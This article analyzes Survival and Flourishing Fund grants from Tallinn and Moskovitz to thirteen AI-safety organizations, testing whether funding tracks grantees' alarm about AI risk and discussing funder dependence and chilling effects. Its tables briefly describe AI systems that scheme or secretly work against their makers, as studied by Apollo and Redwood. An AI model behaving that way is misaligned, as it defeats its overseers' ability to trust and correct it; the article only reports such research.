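Moskovitz and Tallinn both funded grants from the same pool of applications in SFF's 2026 main round, so comparing their grants is fairer than comparing those of two separate foundations. If donors choose grantees by how worried the grantees are about AI, Tallinn's money should have gone mainly to the most worried groups, and money from Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the more moderate Coefficient Giving, mainly to less worried groups.

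### Thirteen organizations

The table below lists organizations roughly from most to least alarmed, judging by their public positions. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) are easy to place. MIRI's leaders called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and CAIS organized a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Research groups rarely publish a probability, and their employees often disagree, so their places in the table are approximate.

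| Organization | View of the risk | Remedy or main work |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon | International halt |
| PauseAI | Extinction is a serious danger and may be near | Immediate pause |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence could wipe out humanity | Ban on superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project | AI could take over within a few years | Forecasts and public warnings |
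| Palisade Research | People could lose control of AI for good | Demonstrations for the public and policymakers |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Very worried, judging by what its head writes | Websites and services for the field |
| CAIS and its Action Fund | Extinction should be a global priority | Research and legislation |
| Redwood Research | AI systems may secretly work against their makers | Safeguards that would hold even then |
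| Apollo Research | AI systems may scheme | Tests for deception, governance work |
| METR | Future systems could be capable of catastrophic harm | Measuring what AI systems can do |
| FAR AI | Advanced AI could be unsafe, with no single estimate | Technical research |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Many risks, of which extinction is one | Policy research |
| Epoch AI | No common position | Data on AI progress |

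### What SFF gave them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names the donor beside each grant amount. The next table shows the totals in thousands of dollars, including matching pledges and the 2024 grants of SFF's Initiative Committee, which recommends some of Tallinn's gifts outside the S-process.

| Organization | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, Tallinn | 2026, Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
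| MIRI | 54 | 1,607 | 0 | 0 | 1,661 |
| PauseAI (Global and German branches) | 0 | 0 | 1,055 | 480 | 1,535 |
| ControlAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Futures Project | 505 | 2,035 | 1,305 | 0 | 3,845 |
| Palisade Research | 586 | 1,133 | 482 | 1,360 | 3,561 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2,434 | 1,311 | 671 | 3,011 | 7,427 |
| CAIS and its Action Fund | 5,067 | 1,061 | 492 | 0 | 6,620 |
| Redwood Research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
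| Apollo Research | 251 | 0 | 9 | 306 | 566 |
| METR | 204 | 548 | 2,201 | 0 | 2,953 |
| FAR AI | 383 | 919 | 104 | 771 | 2,177 |
| GovAI | 0 | 756 | 826 | 0 | 1,582 |
| Epoch AI | 600 | 0 | 104 | 542 | 1,246 |

Pessimism alone doesn't bring a grantee much money from SFF. MIRI, the most pessimistic of the 13, received less over three years than METR. It also received less than two policy groups outside the table: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that received $2.7 million, and the Oxford China Policy Lab, which received $2.5 million. Neither is known for predicting extinction. But SFF does give large sums to some alarmed grantees. The AI Futures Project and Palisade each received more than METR or either policy group.

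Groups that want a halt or a ban have received little. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI together got $3.2 million, about 2 percent of the roughly $138 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in those years. Tallinn accounted for $2.7 million of the $3.2 million. By comparison, he has promised at least $5 million for a prize that SFF advertises on its home page. The prize will go to whoever starts a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another for security risks, under independent supervision, before they release new models. Such inspections are a remedy for people who expect the companies to keep building AI.

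CAIS's funding from SFF has fallen sharply, though its view of the risk has stayed much the same. CAIS and its Action Fund, which lobbies for legislation, together received $5.1 million in 2024 and less than a tenth of that in 2026. Part of the fall came from the Initiative Committee, which gave them $2.3 million in 2024. SFF has listed no grants from that committee since.

The committee's recommendations in 2024 bypassed the panel and totaled about $16.6 million, nearly as much as that year's S-process round. None of this went to the first five organizations in the table. The largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, for work on safe AI. Another $1 million went to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Tallinn could have used this route to support the most alarmed groups whatever the panel thought of them. There is no sign that he did,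 though some of them may not have needed the money.

### Campaigners who dropped out

Grantees' remedies for AI risk seem to explain which of them disappeared from SFF's grants between 2025 and 2026 better than their level of alarm does. In 2025, 26 grantees received at least $450,000 each from SFF. Nine of them do not appear in the 2026 round, although it was almost twice as large. Five of the nine campaign or lobby: MIRI, the CAIS Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute, Encode and the Center for Humane Technology. These five differ widely in how alarmed they are. The Center for Humane Technology is better known for criticizing social media than for warning of extinction.

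This partly fits the complaint that SFF had tried to keep advocacy from taking up too much of its money. But Palisade kept its funding, PauseAI Global newly received $1.5 million, and some of the missing five may not have applied. Turnover at SFF is also high in general, with 40 of the 88 grants in 2025 going to projects that got nothing in 2026.

### Which recommenders paid for alarm

In 2025 the Fairness recommenders gave nothing to the AI Futures Project, MIRI or Palisade. They gave those three nothing in 2024 either, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown of that round by track, and they also gave nothing to CAIS, Apollo, METR or Lightcone. Their largest recommendations in 2024 were for the AI Objectives Institute, a professor at Berkeley and a governance laboratory at Brown University. The pattern looks stable, although the two rounds are not fully independent because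 Irene Solaiman sat on that track both years.

SFF also averages all the recommenders' curves to create a simulated panelist, which gave MIRI nothing in either year. But in 2024 it gave the AI Futures Project $82,000, more than any other group in the sample except CAIS and its Action Fund, which together received $148,000. Recommenders who disagreed about much else apparently agreed that this very alarmed group should get some money. One reason may be that the AI Futures Project makes forecasts, which people can find useful without accepting its conclusions.

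MIRI's income from SFF rose about thirtyfold between 2024 and 2025, and almost all of it came from the Freedom track in both years. Some of the rise came from the track's budget, which was about four times as large in 2025, but MIRI's share of that budget also grew, from under 2 percent to 11 percent. MIRI may have asked for more, or one of the track's three recommenders may have changed. The other two, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, served both years. MIRI's pessimism can't be the reason, because it was already extremely pessimistic in 2024.

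### Two donors, one set of applications

Moskovitz contributed to 70 of the 115 grants in the 2026 round, and Tallinn contributed to all 115. Ten of the 13 organizations in the sample received money. Both men funded six of them, and only Tallinn funded the other four (the AI Futures Project, CAIS, METR and GovAI). Both funded three of the four most alarmed organizations, counting Lightcone, and three of the other six. This small sample therefore shows no clear sign that the two donors divided grantees by level of alarm.

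Counting shared grantees can mislead, however, and the amounts are more informative, because one donor paid only a small share of some joint grants. Tallinn paid $9,000 of Apollo's $315,000, and Moskovitz paid $3,000 of the $1.08 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

| Grants in the 2026 round | Total | Moskovitz's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Palisade and PauseAI Global | $4.6M | 40% |
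| METR, Apollo, FAR AI, GovAI and Epoch AI | $4.9M | 33% |
| Lightcone | $3.7M | 82% |
| All 115 grants | $63.6M | 46% |

Moskovitz's share is slightly lower in the second row than in the first, whereas it would be much higher if the two donors had sorted grantees by alarm. His share varies far more within each row than between the two. For example, he paid for three-quarters of Palisade's grant and none of the AI Futures Project's. He paid a smaller share of PauseAI Global's grant (32 percent) than of the average grant, which might reflect doubts about a pause, but one grant is weak evidence.

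The two men seem to differ in which recommenders they trusted. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, eight grantees got more from the Fairness track in 2025 than from either of the other tracks. Seven of them received money again in 2026. Moskovitz paid nothing toward five of the seven: GovAI, the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and a research collaboration at Berkeley. He paid 6 percent of Cornell's grant and most of FAR AI's.

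The most likely explanation is that Moskovitz gave the Fairness recommenders little or no money to direct. If so, he trusted these panelists less than Tallinn did, even though he has the more moderate reputation and they had shown the least interest in the most alarmed groups. Another possibility is that he left some of these groups to Coefficient Giving, which can support a policy institute without SFF's help. That would not explain why he gave $542,000 to Epoch, which already had a very large grant from Coefficient Giving.

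### The same fortune by another route

Moskovitz's money therefore reaches different groups depending on who recommends the grants. Through SFF he gave $4.9 million to Lightcone, Palisade and PauseAI Global, about a sixth of what he gave in the round. When Coefficient Giving announced its expansion, it named no group campaigning for a halt. On the advice of SFF's recommenders, he also paid $785,000 of the $1.04 million for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, although Good Ventures had at one time ruled out funding some right-of-center work on AI policy.

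Recommenders valued the applications and Moskovitz decided whose judgment to back, so these payments don't show that he likes PauseAI. But he was willing to see his name next to PauseAI's on a public list, two years after he complained about having to answer for his grantees. An alarmed group that wants his money may have more success persuading a recommender he trusts than persuading him.

Coefficient Giving's largest grants are also hard to explain as a simple preference for calmer groups. Redwood, whose work starts from the possibility that AI systems are secretly working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. That is more than twice what SFF gave all 13 organizations in three years. Redwood responds to the danger with technical research, while MIRI campaigns to stop the companies. This suggests that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, cares more about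 what a group proposes to do than about how frightening its assumptions are.

Epoch has funding from both funders, but its $68 million from Coefficient Giving, spread over three years, is more than 50 times what it got through SFF. Simply counting funders would not distinguish Epoch from a group that received half its income from each.

Individual donors and the LTFF matter mostly for organizations too small or too new to interest the big funders. One of these is PauseAI US, which received $30,000 from Dickens. It is separate from the two PauseAI branches in the table and does not appear in SFF's main rounds.

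### What the grant lists hide

Some grants appear under the name of a fiscal sponsor, a non-profit that receives money on behalf of a project without its own charitable status. In the 2026 round, MIRI received $851,000, all of it for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program rather than its own work. In 2024, the AI Futures Project received its grant through a Czech non-profit, and Epoch received its grant through Rethink Priorities.

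The listed amounts can also differ from what the panel wanted. SFF lists $480,000 in 2024 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies AI and ethics, but the panel recommended $32,000. The listed figure is higher because the laboratory already had a large speculation grant, which it was allowed to keep. In 2025 CAIS also kept speculation money beyond what the panel recommended, but the list shows only the recommended $289,000 and omits the additional $145,000. Other figures, such as METR's for 2026, may prove too high because they include matching pledges.

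Of the 327 grantees in the LTFF's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 asked the fund not to publish reports on them (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Their grants came to $1.41 million, a little over a tenth of the money. People might ask for privacy because their work is sensitive, because they don't want an employer to know, or because they don't want to be publicly associated with the fund. If the most alarmed or the most cautious grantees were more likely to ask, the public list would misrepresent whom the fund supports.

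Refusals are the largest gap in the public data. Bergal and colleagues put the LTFF's acceptance rate at 50 percent of the applications it considered fully, and at 37 percent of all applications, including those it rejected at first sight. That is about five unpublished refusals for every three grants on the list. SFF doesn't publish its refusals either, so the zeros for ControlAI and Redwood, and for MIRI in 2026, could mean that the panel turned them down or that they didn't apply.

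### Groups that don't ask

Redwood has little reason to apply to SFF. It would have to fill out a very long form and wait months for a grant, and SFF's grants averaged about $550,000 in 2026, less than 2 percent of what Redwood gets each year from Coefficient Giving. For PauseAI US, a grant of that size would cover more than a year's budget. Groups that a large funder already supports therefore tend to be missing from SFF's list, even if Tallinn thinks highly of them. This makes SFF's and Coefficient Giving's preferences look more different than they are.

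Other groups expect to be turned down, so they don't apply. A commenter connected to Manifund, the forecasting site Manifold and its conference Manifest wrote in 2024 that none of the three had ever received money from Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought that the projects had at first been too hard for an outsider to assess, and that by the time they were better established, Manifest's choice of speakers had probably made them a risk to the funder's reputation. The commenter acknowledged that this was speculation. If it was right, the projects missed out on funding because of politics and community ties, not their views on AI risk.

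Grantees can miss out on funding because they misunderstand a funder's rules. After Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, an anonymous commenter reported hearing that Open Philanthropy's managers had told staff they were no longer working in those areas, but had not heard that staff could look for another donor to pay. Berger replied that the organization was open to this and had twice invited such donors to get in touch. The commenter said this did not match what former grantees believed. Some of those grantees may have given up on money that Berger would have been glad to help them find.

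Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also flag a project as relevant to freedom, to fairness or to both, but they seem to gain little by choosing the label that suits the recommenders with the most money. In 2025, 55 percent of the money went to applications with neither label. The Freedom recommenders directed $14 million, but applications flagged for freedom received less than $12 million from the entire panel, so some of the Freedom recommenders' money went to applications without that flag. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* again promised that recommenders on all three tracks would consider every eligible application. An alarmed group therefore doesn't need to present itself as a fairness project to reach the panel, though it might still tone down its language.

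### Chilling effects

In 2024, Moskovitz acknowledged a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's employees. He did not work in the office, so he took Habryka's word for how they felt, and said he would try to reduce the effect if he could. Critics often find his remark useful, but it is second-hand evidence about employees, not grantees. Nervous employees could still hurt grantees. An investigator who thinks a proposal will annoy the donor may never write it up, and the group will not know that anyone considered it.

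Moskovitz also decided to explain less. He said that each detail he gave about a decision became something else for people to attack, and that the effective altruists' attitude was "give an inch, fight a mile". His frustration is understandable, but grantees who don't know a funder's limits have to guess, and those who can't risk a mistake will probably stay well inside them, which could make them more cautious than the funder wants.

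The critic who thought Open Philanthropy had held back efforts to warn policymakers also made the most detailed complaint about what grantees say. The critic described an intellectual monoculture in which people checked with one another before saying or doing anything, and were criticized more for acting than for failing to act. Many had put their efforts into testing AI models and into companies' voluntary safety policies, which the critic thought showed too much trust in the companies. The critic also doubted that CAIS's statement on extinction would exist if Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, had been closer to Open Philanthropy, because he would have had to write a ten-page document defending the idea first.

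CAIS is an awkward example for this argument because it had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy by 2024. A group could publish a one-sentence statement about extinction, collect signatures from the heads of AI companies and still have had that funder's support. The critic could fairly answer that taking a funder's money is different from belonging to its social circle, and Hendrycks may have felt free to speak because he was outside that circle. If so, the pressure comes from friends and colleagues, and a group could escape it without finding a new donor.

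A policy group might also avoid talking about extinction simply because its staff don't expect it. The critic allowed for this. In the critic's view, people at Open Philanthropy thought that AI could turn out in many ways and that nobody knew how hard the technical problem would be, while the critic thought that superintelligence was coming and that there was a substantial chance the world was not on track to handle it. Someone with the first view who talks mainly about testing and standards isn't hiding anything. To find out whether funding silences people, one would have to compare what they say in public and in private.

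The outspoken groups in the sample provide little evidence that bluntness ruins a group's funding. Palisade's income from SFF has grown every year, and Moskovitz paid most of its latest grant. PauseAI Global got its first large grant from SFF while it was calling for an immediate pause. However, the sample favors groups that survived, because a group that toned down its message would no longer look outspoken, and one that closed for lack of money would not be in the table.

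### Depending on one funder

A group's willingness to speak plainly should depend on how much it has to lose. Suppose a group with a $2 million budget thinks a blunt public statement would raise the chance of losing its main funder by 10 percentage points and bring in $100,000 from new supporters.

| Main funder's share of the budget | Expected loss | Expected gain | Better to speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
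| 80% | $160,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 30% | $60,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The funder's attitude is the same in both rows, but the answer changes because the group's dependence on the funder changes. The 10 points are only the group's guess, so even a false rumor that the funder dislikes blunt statements can keep people quiet.

Finding more donors would help, but grantees rarely have the money to do it. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that a non-profit doing $200,000 of work typically gets a grant of $200,000, which leaves nothing for finding the next donor. Sales and marketing, by contrast, may make up 20 to 60 percent of a growing company's costs. On this account, a funder that pays only for the work unintentionally keeps its grantees dependent on it.

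Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy had made the problem worse. Besides running LessWrong, Lightcone had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a program intended to bring in donors other than Tallinn. He said that Open Philanthropy gave Lightspeed almost nothing, and that its staff and people close to them had discouraged him from working on either project. Habryka had been relying on Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, to pay for an alternative source of grants. After it stopped paying for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong, he largely gave up on Lightspeed.

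Another participant saw nothing wrong with the refusal, arguing that it was natural for Tallinn to pay for these projects because he was the donor they served, and that money from Open Philanthropy would have made them less independent. Habryka accepted that the refusal was "not a crazy decision", but he had asked only for development and running costs, and he minded the discouragement more. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged Habryka. He too wanted more funders, and expected that having to look for them would be good for everyone in the long run.

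The short run was harder for the groups that lost money in the 2024 exit, and Berger apologized to them for failing to anticipate how much it would surprise them. Rethink Priorities, besides its trouble over animals, seems to have lost significant funding for research on digital minds. It replaced some of this but got no long-term commitments. One reader compared such exits to mass layoffs, which require more notice under American law than dismissing a single worker because many people are then looking for the same jobs at once. Similarly, when one funder leaves a whole area, its former grantees all turn to the few remaining donors.

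SFF hopes its matching pledges will reduce this dependence, but they can't help a group with no other donors to approach. MIRI's whole 2025 award was either a speculation grant or a pledge, so MIRI had to find donors outside SFF who shared its pessimism or at least didn't mind it.

In 2024, after Moskovitz stopped funding Lightcone, Habryka told him publicly that the overall effect of his giving was "quite bad for the world". The criticism evidently didn't disqualify Lightcone, which two years later received $3 million of Moskovitz's money, the most he gave any group in the SFF round. But that money made up 82 percent of Lightcone's grant in that round, so Lightcone is again relying heavily on a donor who has already left once.
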